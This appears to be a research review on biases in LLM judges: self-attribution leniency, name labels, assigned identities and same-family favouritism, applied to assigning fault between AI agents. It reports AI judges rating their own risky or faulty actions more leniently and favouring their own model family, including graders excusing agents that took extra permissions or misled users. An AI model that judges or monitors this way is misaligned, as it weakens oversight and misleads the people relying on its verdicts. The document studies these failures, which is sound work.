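A warning might preserve useful suggestions while making a judge more careful. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), judges missed errors after reading a faulty record about whether documents were current. When warned that the record was incomplete, Gemini and GPT-5.5 caught most or all of the errors it had made them miss, and Claude caught seven of eight. But the judges also went back to raising false alarms about as often as they had without the record, and the test used only 24 pairs of cases.

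*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a warning in one experiment with GPT-4.1. Accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5% when the model saw a wrong earlier verdict, and a warning reduced the estimated fall to zero. The material containing the verdict also differed in other ways, so the verdict may not have caused the whole fall. Judges did not assign fault between agents in either experiment, and a warning may work less well for that task.

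### GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 as auditors

Arslan also repeated the clause test with two stronger auditors, using about 200 cases for each combination of chain and correct or wrong suggestion. The plan for this check preceded its data collection, although it wasn't part of the original registration. These are the results when the agents' suggestion was wrong:

| Auditor | Chain model | Accuracy with the clause | Accuracy without it |
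|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 Mini | 5.0% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.0% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-4.1 Mini | 13.5% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.0% | 76.5% |

Both auditors did better on both chains without the clause, so the problem isn't confined to weaker models. With the clause removed, GPT-5 was less accurate than Qwen3-30B on GPT chains.

Each auditor judged one chain from its own family and one from the other, but the table does not test same-family leniency. Every agent in a given chain ran on the same model, so any accusation fell on the same family whichever step the auditor picked. The same is true of the automatically generated Who&When logs.

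Comparing results across the two chains doesn't solve this. Without the clause, Claude Sonnet 5 was 24 points more accurate than GPT-5 on GPT chains and 52 points more accurate on Claude chains. A higher score here means that Sonnet 5 was better at finding where the fault entered the chain, so the wider gap on Claude chains may reflect an easier understanding of a sibling model's reports rather than some affinity between Claude models. The sets of cases also differed, since each chain's own mistakes determined which cases counted as having a wrong suggestion.

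An auditor could have been lenient towards a whole chain by declining to blame anyone. The published results for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 include their accuracy but not how often they declined, so we can't tell whether this happened.

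## Risky actions rated as the model's own or as another's

The auditors in the supply-chain test and the models in the Ambiguous Failure Benchmark judged work they had not done themselves. In most of the tests in *Self-Attribution Bias*, by Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, models rated actions they had taken themselves. The researchers kept each action fixed and changed only where it appeared in the conversation.

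### Three places for the same action

In a conversation with a language model, the software marks each turn as the user's or the model's. In the baseline condition, the user presented the action in a new conversation and asked the model to rate it. In the previous-turn condition, the action appeared in the model's earlier turn, and the user asked for a rating. In the same-turn condition, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply. In the previous-turn and same-turn conditions, only the action's position indicated its author (implicit authorship).

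In the spoiled food case, the baseline would be like pasting the truck booking into a new chat and asking how risky it was, instead of asking the shipping agent right after it made the booking.

The judges were models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. The paper reports ten judges but lists eleven. They rated how correct a software patch was, or how risky an action was, from 0 to 10. Many of the patches were attempts to fix real bugs from SWE-bench, a public collection with tests that show whether a fix works. Other experiments used insecure patches, responses to phishing emails, and leaks of confidential documents.

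### How far the ratings moved

The SWE-bench patches give the clearest evidence because the tests establish which ones worked. Khullar and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. AUROC is the probability that the model rated a randomly chosen working patch higher than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

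When models rated their own patches, AUROC was 0.99 if the patches appeared in a user's message, 0.92 in the previous-turn condition and 0.89 in the same-turn condition. Out of 100 pairs of one passing and one failing patch, the judge would put about one, eight and 11 in the wrong order, respectively. The ratings rose mostly for patches that failed the tests. An inability to recognise the failures can't explain this, since the same model recognised them when the patches appeared in a user's message.

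In one setting, implicit authorship made a model five times as likely to approve a patch. The researchers kept only patches with a security flaw, so every approval was a mistake.

Some individual ratings reversed completely. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 for risk at baseline and 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the model's favour were five to ten times as common as reversals against it, so they weren't just noise.

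An earlier version of the work, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025), reports that the mean risk rating for 65 high-risk computer tasks, such as clicking a phishing link, fell from 82 to 61 out of 100 in the previous-turn condition. It fell by less in the same-turn condition, 15.6 points, although both versions describe the same-turn effect as the strongest. Which effect is larger probably depends on the task. Waiting until the next turn to ask for a rating doesn't remove the bias.

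These averages may overstate the leniency because the researchers excluded some computer-task cases, in which a model refused to accept that it had taken the harmful action or substituted a safer one. The models in those cases may have been the most critical of the action.

Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating the risk of a patch. More reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias, though it did in some cases. The researchers suggest that in those cases the conversation may have looked less like something the model had written itself.

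### Stating the author in words

The researchers also tested whether simply stating who wrote a patch had the same effect. They left insecure patches in the user's message and varied whether the prompt attributed them to the judge, to another model or to nobody. Each judge's average risk ratings for the three versions typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. Ratings dropped much further when the patch appeared in the judge's own turn.

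One possible reason is that a statement such as "you wrote this" is only a claim by the user, which a model may give little or no weight, whereas an action in the model's own turn is part of the conversation it is continuing. But *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that explicit labels shift scores on other tasks, so the result shouldn't be generalised to all labels.

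Deleting "the shipping agent wrote this" from the prompt would do little to prevent this bias if the booking stayed in the judge's own turn.

### Whether the model really took the action

The bias was strongest when the judge had produced the action itself. When Khullar and colleagues put one model's patches into another model's turn, the judge's ratings often stayed close to the baseline. AUROC for patches by another model was 0.99 in both the previous-turn and same-turn conditions, compared with 0.92 and 0.89 respectively for a judge's own patches.

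This counts against the simple explanation that a follow-up question invites softer answers than a fresh request, since that should have raised the ratings of everybody's patches. Instead, the judges seem to have recognised their own work in some way. Testing a judge on stored examples by other authors could therefore make it look more reliable than it would be on its own actions.

The paper's text attributes these results to one judge, Claude Sonnet 4, but a caption describes GPT-5 rating its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's. If the caption is right, the difference between judges could explain part of the gap between 0.99 and 0.89. The fall from the baseline is more reliable because it compares ratings of the same patches by the model that wrote them.

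In the phishing and scam scenarios, the judges' risk ratings fell substantially when actions appeared as their own, even though none of the judges had generated them. The results for essays that the judges hadn't written are harder to interpret. According to the paper's text, models more often rated an essay as less harmful when it appeared as their own, but the paper's ranking of average shifts shows only three of ten models becoming more lenient. The signs in that ranking may be reversed, but either way the models did not all shift in the same direction.

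Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, also tested models on errors they hadn't made, and found a larger effect of where the error appeared. He inserted identical errors into either the user's message or the model's own reply, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. He defined the blind spot as the proportional drop in success rate when the error was in the model's reply instead of the user's message. A model that recovered from 80% of errors in the user's message and 28% in its own reply would have a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 open-source models without built-in reasoning was 64.5%.

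Position may have mattered more in Tsui's study because Tsui didn't ask his models to check anything. In the own-reply condition, they carried on writing after the error, whereas Khullar and colleagues directly asked their judges for a rating. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, which suggests that the models could often correct themselves but didn't start to. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none.

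Tsui also examined the internal activations of two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. He computed the average difference between the activations when an error was in the model's own reply and when it was in the user's message. Shifting the activations towards the user-message state made the models correct more of the errors in their own replies. This is causal evidence that marking a turn as the user's or the model's affects correction. But the design can't separate authorship from position, so Tsui limits his claim to the role that the conversation assigns.

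When Tsui presented models' real, uncorrected mistakes as somebody else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. He treats this as a lower bound on the share of mistakes that a model knew enough to catch in its own output. A model may miss many of the rest, whoever they are attributed to, because it doesn't know the right answer. The 64.5% figure therefore shouldn't be read as the share of its own mistakes that a model would excuse.

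### The grid of judges and authors

A model judging a dispute would normally receive the agents' actions in a file, with nothing to mark them as its own. Gabriel Wu, who works on training models to confess to misbehaviour, asked in a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong whether models go easier on their own outputs than on other models', with or without implicit authorship.

Khullar replied with a grid that has judges as rows and authors as columns, so models' ratings of their own work lie on the diagonal. When the patches appeared without a cue, ratings on the diagonal differed little from the rest, and the caption describes the systematic leniency as minimal. In the previous-turn condition, models rated themselves more leniently, and Wu took this as a clear yes to that half of his question.

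The baseline result is more relevant to an appointed judge, and it is somewhat reassuring, but the caption doesn't include an estimate of how large a difference the data could have missed. The models that wrote the patches also differ in skill, so a strong model might rate its own patches higher because they are better. Wu suggested addressing this with a comparison that balances each pair of models.

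He also noticed that almost every judge seemed to score GPT-5's patches worse than those of the much smaller GPT-5-nano, and wondered whether the judges were detecting much at all. If they weren't, the lack of leniency would mean little. The labels may explain part of this, because the caption describes the grid as showing correctness but the ratings in its top row as harmfulness, for which a lower number is better. One judge also achieved an AUROC of 0.99, which is hard to reconcile with poor judgement on its part.

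The grid includes sibling models, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The published analysis compares the diagonal with all the other cells combined, which groups sibling models with models from other developers. So it doesn't show whether GPT-5 is more lenient towards GPT-5-mini than towards Claude.

### From a risk rating to a finding of fault

*Self-Attribution Bias* measured how models rate the risk and correctness of actions. Its judges did not decide what had caused a loss, divide fault between two systems or set a remedy, and they rated actions without learning the outcomes. Once a booking has led to spoiled food, a model can hardly call the booking safe, so any leniency would have to take another form, such as excusing the failure to ask about the temperature.

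Knowing about the loss could even weaken the bias. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that some models claimed authorship of successful attempts at software tasks more often than failed ones. If leniency depends on a model recognising an action as its own, the model might be less lenient when it knows the action failed, because it might be less likely to recognise it. A loss could also strengthen the bias by giving the model more to excuse. The ratings can't show which is more likely.

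These results suggest that how a company asks who was at fault can affect the answer. If the carrier asks the shipping agent in the same session where the agent booked the truck, the booking appears in the agent's own turn and the agent did make it. Ratings were most lenient under those conditions. A fresh copy of the same model that reads the log as a third party is much closer to the baseline, where the grid showed little leniency. The two could disagree about the same evidence.

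A fresh judge could still pick up the first agent's bias from that agent's report, much as Arslan's auditor picked up agents' mistakes. The carrier could reduce this risk by having a fresh copy write the report from the raw log. Khullar and colleagues say that moving the action and the record into a new context is a fairly easy way to avoid the failures they found. They also note that developers may not do this because a follow-up question in the same conversation is simpler, and cheaper because it can reuse earlier computation.

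Direct evidence that a fresh session improves a review is weak. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, had Claude Opus 4.6 look for 150 errors inserted into 30 programs, documents and scripts. A review in a new session scored 28.6% on F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Song excluded one run because its records were unreliable, and the remaining records are unverified. The errors were inserted deliberately, so the experiment didn't test whether a fresh session helps a model find its own mistakes.

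Implicit authorship can also enter a case by accident. Software that loads the spoiled food log into the judge as a chat might mark the shipping agent's messages as the judge's own turns, even if a different model wrote them. An experimenter can also do this deliberately, varying where the booking appears in the chat independently of which model made it. The experimenter also needs to check the text for hidden traces. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, a leftover tag invisible in the usual transcript viewer changed how often Claude Opus 4.5 claimed to have written a text on some datasets.

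## How the name of the responsible model changes a judgement

The file in the spoiled food case would probably name the model behind each agent, perhaps in a contract or a log header. In some experiments on name labels, a few words naming a model shifted nearly every judge's scores, while in others names made almost no difference. None of these experiments had a model divide fault for a loss.

### Story elements labelled as the judge's own

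Judges reading ordinary text may recognise a model's style whatever the label says. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* avoids this problem by giving its judges no text written by a model. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from the same pool of 200 ready-made sentences. The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four criteria, such as originality and coherence. The wording could not reveal which model had made a selection, but the models' choices differed enough for a simple classifier to identify the model 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

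In the blind condition, the selections had no labels. Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores, led by Kimi K2.6 with a gap of 1.09 points. Nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly, however, so the gap could reflect quality. The researchers separated the two with a regression:

score = β₀ + β_S × own + judge effect + selector effect + selection effect

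"Own" is 1 if the judge made the selection and 0 otherwise. The judge effect captures how strict a judge is, the selector effect captures how good a model's selections generally are, and the selection effect allows for repeated scores of the same selection. β_S is then the extra credit judges give their own work.

With all ten judges, β_S was +0.181 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.23). But two of them, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, barely distinguished between selections and put at least 81% of their scores for each criterion on two adjacent numbers. Without these two, β_S was +0.003 (−0.05 to 0.06).

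A judge that doesn't distinguish good work from bad can probably appear to favour itself. If a model gives everything a similar score while other judges mark its selections down, the regression treats the gap as self-preference. Similarly, a judge that split the fault equally in every dispute would look lenient whenever a model from its own family was mostly to blame.

Individual judges can also be biased when the average effect is near zero. When the researchers kept all ten judges but let the size of the effect differ between them, the average of 0.181 was no longer distinguishable from zero, and the standard deviation between judges was 0.41. Some judges seem to favour their own selections and others to mark them down, which matters to two companies that will have only one judge.

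For the labelled condition, the researchers matched each judge's own selections with other models' selections that it had scored almost identically when blind. There were 40 pairs per judge. The judge scored each selection alone, once under a prompt that called it "your own selection" and once under a prompt that attributed it to "another language model", with three repetitions of each. No prompt named a model. A second regression separated the label from the truth:

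score = β₀ + β_L × label + β_A × actual + β_LA × (label × actual) + judge effect + selection effect

The effect of the authorship label in the prompt, β_L, was +0.43 points. The effect of who had actually made the selection was +0.02, and the interaction, which tests whether the label worked differently on a judge's real work, was −0.01. Neither of the last two was distinguishable from zero.

The researchers also compared each judge's labelled scores with its blind scores:

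| Judge | Change when labelled as its own | Change when labelled as another model's | Gap between labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.131 | −0.523 | 0.654 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.302 | −0.339 | 0.641 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.175 | −0.444 | 0.619 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.147 | −0.386 | 0.533 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.081 | −0.265 | 0.346 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.443 | +0.101 | 0.342 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.126 | −0.195 | 0.321 |
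| GPT-5.5 | −0.019 | −0.340 | 0.321 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.275 | −0.023 | 0.298 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.192 | −0.384 | 0.192 |

All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own than to those labelled as another model's. Six raised scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the other label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised scores under the "own" label, but their changes under the other label could be chance. GPT-5.5 only lowered scores under the other label. Llama 4 Maverick lowered scores under both labels, but by less under "own".

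The gap between labels is more reliable than its split into a bonus and a penalty, because both labelled prompts, unlike the blind one, also included the information that the selector had picked the elements as most useful for a single story. This could have moved scores under both labels, as it may have done with Llama, but it can't explain a difference between them.

When a judge divides fault between two AI agents, favouring one would look the same as penalising the other. Suppose one judge excuses the carrier's shipping agent because it belongs to the judge's own model family, and another is harsh on the retailer's ordering agent because it belongs to a different family from the judge. Either judge could move ten points of fault from the carrier to the retailer.

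The same researchers repeated the labelled test with research proposals, after a model outside the panel had rewritten them all in a uniform style. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.196, novelty by 0.244 and excitement by 0.206, but lowered feasibility by 0.116. The direction of a label's effect may therefore depend on the question. This could also happen when a model judges fault, because it has to answer several questions, such as whether the shipping agent could have known that the food needed cooling and whether it ought to have asked.

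### Names with good and bad reputations

The judge also associates a real name with whatever it has learned about that model. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write short blog posts for ten titles. The three models then picked the best post for each title and rated all the posts. They did both with no labels, with true labels, and with two sets of false labels that rotated the names.

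Gemini picked its own posts 45.3% of the time when they had no label, 11.3% when they carried its own name, and 51.4% when they carried Claude's. Claude picked its own posts 46.7% of the time without labels and 60% under its own name. Replacing its name with ChatGPT's lowered that rate only slightly, to 54.2%, but replacing it with Gemini's lowered it to 18.5%. ChatGPT picked its own posts slightly less often with true labels than without labels, and picked Claude's more often.

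The figures from Saraf and colleagues fit a reputation effect, in which Claude's name helps a post and Gemini's name hurts it whichever model is judging, better than a preference for posts that judges believe are their own. The paper reports such a preference in the first set of false labels, but in both choices it cites, the judge picked posts that it had written but that carried a rival's name. The evidence is thin, with ten titles and no significance tests, and the models are more than a year old. The labels also changed ratings of individual qualities much less than the choice of a best post, by at most 12 percentage points compared with up to 50.

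A test with a single judge can't separate a model's reputation from the judge's leniency towards its own model. If a GPT judge puts 50% of the fault on the shipping agent when the file calls it a GPT model, and 60% when the file calls it a Claude model, either could explain the ten-point gap. If a Claude judge gives the same two answers, the gap reflects reputation, because both judges are more lenient towards the GPT name. If the Claude judge gives 60% and 50% instead, each judge is favouring its own name. In general, when each judge's gap is calculated as the fault assigned under the Claude name minus the fault assigned under the GPT name, half the sum of the two gaps measures reputation, and half the difference measures the favour each judge shows its own name.

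### Telling a model which model it is

A name can mark an agent as the judge's own kind only if the judge identifies its own name correctly. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) found by accident that some models did not. They ran 72 experiments, with about 41,000 queries to eight models. Most used a word-association task in which the model had to write one of two names, such as "GPT" or "Gemini", after each word in a list of pleasant and unpleasant words. A score of 0.5 means no preference, and 1 means the model always matched its own name with the pleasant words and its rival's with the unpleasant ones.

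On its public website, GPT-4o scored 0.98 against Gemini. Through the programming interface that developers use, it scored 0.53, indistinguishable from no preference. The website's hidden instructions apparently began by telling the model that it was ChatGPT, while the programming interface included no such instruction. When Lehr and colleagues added one line with the model's true identity, the score rose to 0.94. When they told GPT-4o that it was Gemini, the score fell to 0.002, an almost complete preference for Gemini. Gemini 2.0 Flash followed a false identity less consistently. It switched to preferring Claude when told it was Claude, but showed no clear preference when told it was GPT.

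Models even favoured an invented model, Kingo, when the prompt gave them that identity. They couldn't have had an opinion of Kingo beforehand, so its reputation can't explain the result. Mentioning a name wasn't enough either, because a prompt saying "You are not ChatGPT" did not have the same effect as "You are ChatGPT".

It is harder to tell whether the models were only playing a part. Lehr and colleagues argue that they were not, because an instruction to be neutral and unbiased barely reduced the preference. That test is not decisive, since a model can play ChatGPT and ignore a request for neutrality at the same time. Their better evidence comes from a version of the task that replaced the model names with pronouns, where models matched "me" with pleasant words even when the prompt gave them no identity.

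In three of the experiments, which were closer to business decisions, the models rated job candidates who had praised one model and dismissed another, security software built on one model or its rival, and the safety of a hospital chatbot. In 20 of 24 tests they gave significantly higher ratings to the option linked to their assigned identity. GPT-4o did so in all 12 of its tests, while Gemini did so in eight, showed no preference in three and favoured the rival in one.

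The differences were often below a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and some partly reflected reputation. When the prompt identified GPT-4o as ChatGPT, the model rated a GPT-powered chatbot 0.15 points safer than a Gemini-powered one. When the prompt identified it as Gemini, it rated the Gemini-powered chatbot 0.55 points safer. On average, the chatbot that matched the assigned identity gained about 0.35 points from the match. Apart from this effect, the ratings favoured the Gemini-powered chatbot by about 0.20 points under either identity.

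In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in 2026, Anthropic tested the effect of labels on a task closer to judging fault. Several Claude models scored how safely an AI agent had behaved in invented work sessions. In some sessions the agent had done something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user. Each prompt named either Claude or another frontier model as the source of the session, but a different small model had produced them all.

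Claude Haiku 4.5 was measurably more lenient when it believed that a Claude model was responsible, especially if its instructions reminded it that it was Claude. This agrees with the results on assigned identity. For Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the difference was below 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and for an earlier version of Mythos Preview it was below 0.1 and not significantly different from zero. Sonnet 4.6 fell in between. Because the label "Claude" covers both the grader and other models in its family, the test can't distinguish leniency toward the grader's own model from leniency toward the family. The test also didn't include a second party who would be blamed instead, and the developer was testing its own models.

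A model may also respond to a familiar name by declining to judge. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), which describes a tool that writes and scores behavioural tests automatically, measured how often models favoured themselves when they were supposed to be neutral. A typical test offers several research abstracts of similar quality and attributes one to the model making the choice. Claude Opus 4.1 scored each response for bias from 1 to 10, and a score of 7 or more counted as biased.

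Among the four Claude models in Gupta and colleagues' case study, Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased, as an earlier Anthropic evaluation had found. The measure is better for ranking models than for estimating the size of the bias, because a neutral model would sometimes choose its own option anyway and the tool doesn't compare each choice with the same choice under another label. More reasoning reduced the bias of Claude Sonnet 4. Gupta and colleagues report that the model more often recognised the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option, rather than spreading its choices more evenly.

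### A medical test in which names changed little

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a large effect of names. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 real questions from doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question. For each answer, the main measure of bias is the average rank given by the other seven models minus the rank given by the model that wrote it. If the others rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is +2.

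With names hidden, all eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 positions on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. For 200 of the questions, the researchers then told the judges which model wrote each answer. On those questions, the average bias fell from 1.24 positions with names hidden to 1.15 with names shown, a reduction of 0.094 positions (95% confidence interval 0.040 to 0.148), or about 8%.

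Ansari and colleagues found slightly more bias when names were hidden, so their conclusion that hiding names deals with very little of the problem overstates the benefit of hiding them. Seven of the eight judges showed less bias with names visible, but only the change for Claude Opus 5 remained significant after correcting for testing eight judges.

Some or all of that one reduction could be due to a good reputation among the other judges, because the measure also falls if they rank Opus 5's answers higher once they see its name. The published comparison doesn't separate this effect from Opus 5 ranking its own answers lower. Opus 5 could hardly have ranked its own answers higher when it saw its name, since it already placed them above 99.4% of the competing ones when names were hidden. The two GPT judges also had limited room to rank their own answers higher, since they already placed them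 above about 90% and 94% of the others.

Still, the ceiling doesn't explain the whole result. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked its own answers above only 57% of competitors, and the two Qwen models ranked theirs above 30% and 19%. Names could have raised these figures considerably, but none of the three models showed a clear increase in bias.

### Why the results may differ

Khullar and colleagues also found that explicit attribution had little effect in their test of insecure software patches. No experiment has varied the differences between these studies one at a time, so any explanation of why their results differ is an inference.

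Part of the disagreement is about the size of the label effect. On a ten-point scale, it would be about 0.7 points for story elements and about 0.2 for research proposals. The 0.2-point effect would be well within the half-point range that Khullar and colleagues reported.

The effect of a label probably depends on the task too. An insecure patch has a definite flaw, while the originality of a set of story elements is largely a matter of taste, so a label can more easily change the judgement. The small effects for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 are consistent with this, because misleading a user is hard to excuse whichever model did it. In the food case, a label might then have little influence on the judgement of whether the temperature field was blank, and more on the judgement of whether the shipping agent should have asked about it.

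Taste can't explain the medical result, since judges have plenty of discretion when ranking good clinical answers. The wording may explain it instead. "Your own selection" identifies the work as the judge's own whichever model is judging, whereas a label such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" does so only if the judge identifies itself as GPT-5.6 Sol. The medical prompt gave every judge the role of an expert American physician, which could have weakened the link between the judge and its name, judging by the experiments on assigned identity. The medical answers were also full prose, so a judge might have responded to its own style even without the name. The story elements offered no such cue, so any effect had to come from the label.

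When a judge is shown eight model names instead of "another language model", its verdicts may also reflect what it associates with each name. A poor reputation could cancel the advantage of being the judge's own model, as seems to have happened when Gemini 2.5 Flash was shown its own name on its posts.

### Redacting names from a fault file

Removing the model names from the file takes little effort and removes two possible influences on the judgement, the judge's response to its own name and its bias for or against the other model. That bias is a reason to redact the names even when the judge comes from an unrelated developer.

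The labels that replace the models' names have to be neutral for both parties. "Agent A" and "Agent B" would work, but "another language model" is the wording that led most of the judges of story elements to give lower scores. Removing only one name is no better, because the judge could still favour or penalise the party that is still named.

Model names also appear indirectly, for instance in error messages, billing records, or a copy of an agent's instructions that begins "You are ChatGPT". Developers' names need to be removed too. GPT-4o matched OpenAI with pleasant words and Google with unpleasant ones 98% of the time when Lehr and colleagues told it that it was ChatGPT, but only 10% of the time when they told it that it was Gemini. The judge's own instructions also need checking, since telling the judge which model it is may strengthen the effect of any name left in.

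Removing a model's name leaves its writing unchanged, and the medical judges strongly favoured their own answers even without names. How much this limits redaction probably depends on what is in the file. Timestamps and form fields resemble the story selections, where blind judges showed no clear self-preference on average. A long explanation written by the shipping agent is closer to a medical answer, so deleting the name might make very little difference.

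A model's name can also be relevant evidence. If a particular version is known to ignore blank fields, the retailer will want the judge to hear about it. An expert could describe the defect without naming the model, though a well-known defect might identify the model anyway.

Hiding the names also prevents a judge from recognising a conflict of interest and declining the case, which Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes did when it had more time to reason. The companies know which models their agents run on, so they can check for that conflict when they choose the judge, before anyone redacts the file.

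## Favour towards models of the same family

If the shipping agent runs on one GPT model and the judge on another, the judge could favour the agent because the two models write or reason alike, even with the names redacted. Most experiments on self-preference can't isolate this kind of favour, because the judges also score their own outputs.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, designed an experiment in which no judge scored its own output, so any favour towards the judge's family had to benefit a sibling model. They used four model families that anyone can download, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family supplied one answer to each of 194 open-ended prompts, giving six pairs of answers per prompt. One judge from each family picked the better answer in every pair, once in each order, for a total of 9,312 judgements.

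Each answer scored 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, averaged over the two orders. A judge's support for a family is the average score of all that family's answers, so 50% means that they won as often as they lost.

### Quality, favour and dislike

If a Qwen judge prefers a Qwen answer to a Yi answer, there are at least three possible reasons. The scores in this table are invented, and each pair gives the Qwen answer first:

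| Reason | Scores the answers deserve | Scores in the judge's view | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Qwen answer is better | 8 and 7 | 8 and 7 | Qwen |
| The judge favours Qwen | 7 and 7 | 8 and 7 | Qwen |
| The judge dislikes Yi | 7 and 7 | 7 and 6 | Qwen |

In this comparison, one answer can win only if the other loses, so all three reasons lead to the same verdict. Using more prompts doesn't help distinguish between them, because a family that writes better answers will keep winning.

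Awuni and colleagues deal with quality by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. If Qwen answers win only because they are better, judges from the other families should prefer them just as often. The reasoning can be written as

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b_c + γ_jc

where P(j, c) is the support that judge j gives family c, b_c is the general strength of that family's answers, and γ_jc is whatever this particular judge adds or takes away. The γ terms add up to zero for each judge and for each family.

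The obvious measure of bias is the judge's support for its own family f minus its average support for the other three. This works out as 4/3 × (b_f + γ_ff), so it mixes bias with quality. The corrected measure is the support that family f gets from its own judge minus the average support it gets from the other three judges. This works out as 4/3 × γ_ff, because the quality term is the same for every judge and cancels. This is the family lift, and these are the results:

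| Family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Family lift (points) | Uncorrected measure (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 6 |

After correcting for answer quality, the Qwen and Yi judges favoured other models in their own families by the same amount. The uncorrected measure makes the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge look fair because Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest. The average effect was 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4), and the effect was statistically significant for each family.

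The correction removes the effect of differences in quality but doesn't separate favour from dislike. A Qwen judge that adds a point to every Qwen answer would give the same verdicts as one that takes a point off every other family's answers. Dislike of a single rival is easier to detect, because the judge would also rate that rival unusually low against third families. The distinction doesn't change how fault is split within one dispute, but it matters for the judge's other cases. A GPT judge that specifically dislikes Claude models would also be unfair to a Claude agent in a dispute with a Gemini agent.

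### How reliable the family lift is

In a regression, answers from the judge's own family had about 31% higher odds of winning. Controlling for the family's strength, the answer's length and its similarity in style to the judge's own writing left the effect about the same. Adding human verdicts on a subset of 248 pairs also left it about the same, but this human check is rough, since the two annotators agreed on only 266 of the 400 pairs they labelled.

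The order of the answers had a larger effect than family. Judges picked the first answer 77.8% of the time, and changing the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. Gemma 2, the most extreme judge, picked a different winner in 78.8% of pairs. Random inconsistency can't explain this rate, because a judge that picks its preferred answer with probability *p* each time would contradict itself with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 50%. The rate is about what one would expect from a judge that picks the first answer 88% of the time regardless of content.

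Averaging the two orders turns these reversals into ties. This prevents position bias from creating a family lift, but it also hides any favour on those pairs. Among pairs where the judge picked the same answer in both orders, the lift was 21.1 points. Awuni and colleagues don't treat this as a corrected estimate because that subset over-represents the more consistent judges. A company testing a judge of fault should swap the order of the two agents in the file, or it could mistake position bias for family favour.

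The size of the lift also depends on which models judge. Without the Qwen judge, the average falls from 6.7 points to 3.7. A second run, with the smaller model from each family as judge, gave 6.6 points. But the paper lists only two models per family, and both runs used the same answers. If the smaller models wrote those answers, they were scoring their own work in the second run, so that run would be weak evidence of favour towards other models of the same family.

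### Evidence from other models

All four families in that experiment date from 2024. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had already separated favour towards siblings from self-preference by using an outside measure of quality. Nine models answered 596 prompts, giving 5,364 answers, and the same nine models scored them on qualities such as completeness and faithfulness. Three trained people also scored each answer, and their average served as its true quality in this regression:

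judge's score = α + δ_judge + β_judge × human score + γ_judge × own + λ_family × sibling + quality effect

Here δ is how high the judge scores in general, and β is how closely its scores follow the human ones. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer, and "sibling" is 1 if another model from its family did. γ and λ are the extra credit the judge gives to its own answers and to its siblings' answers, respectively, compared with an equally good answer from an unrelated model. The quality effect accounts for some qualities getting higher scores than others.

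The Claude and GPT judges favoured other models from their own families, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not. The result held when Spiliopoulou and colleagues controlled for length and when they replaced the human scores with scores from models in other families. The biases were small, but most average quality scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0, so a shift of 0.02, about the size of the self-preference they found, could change a ranking.

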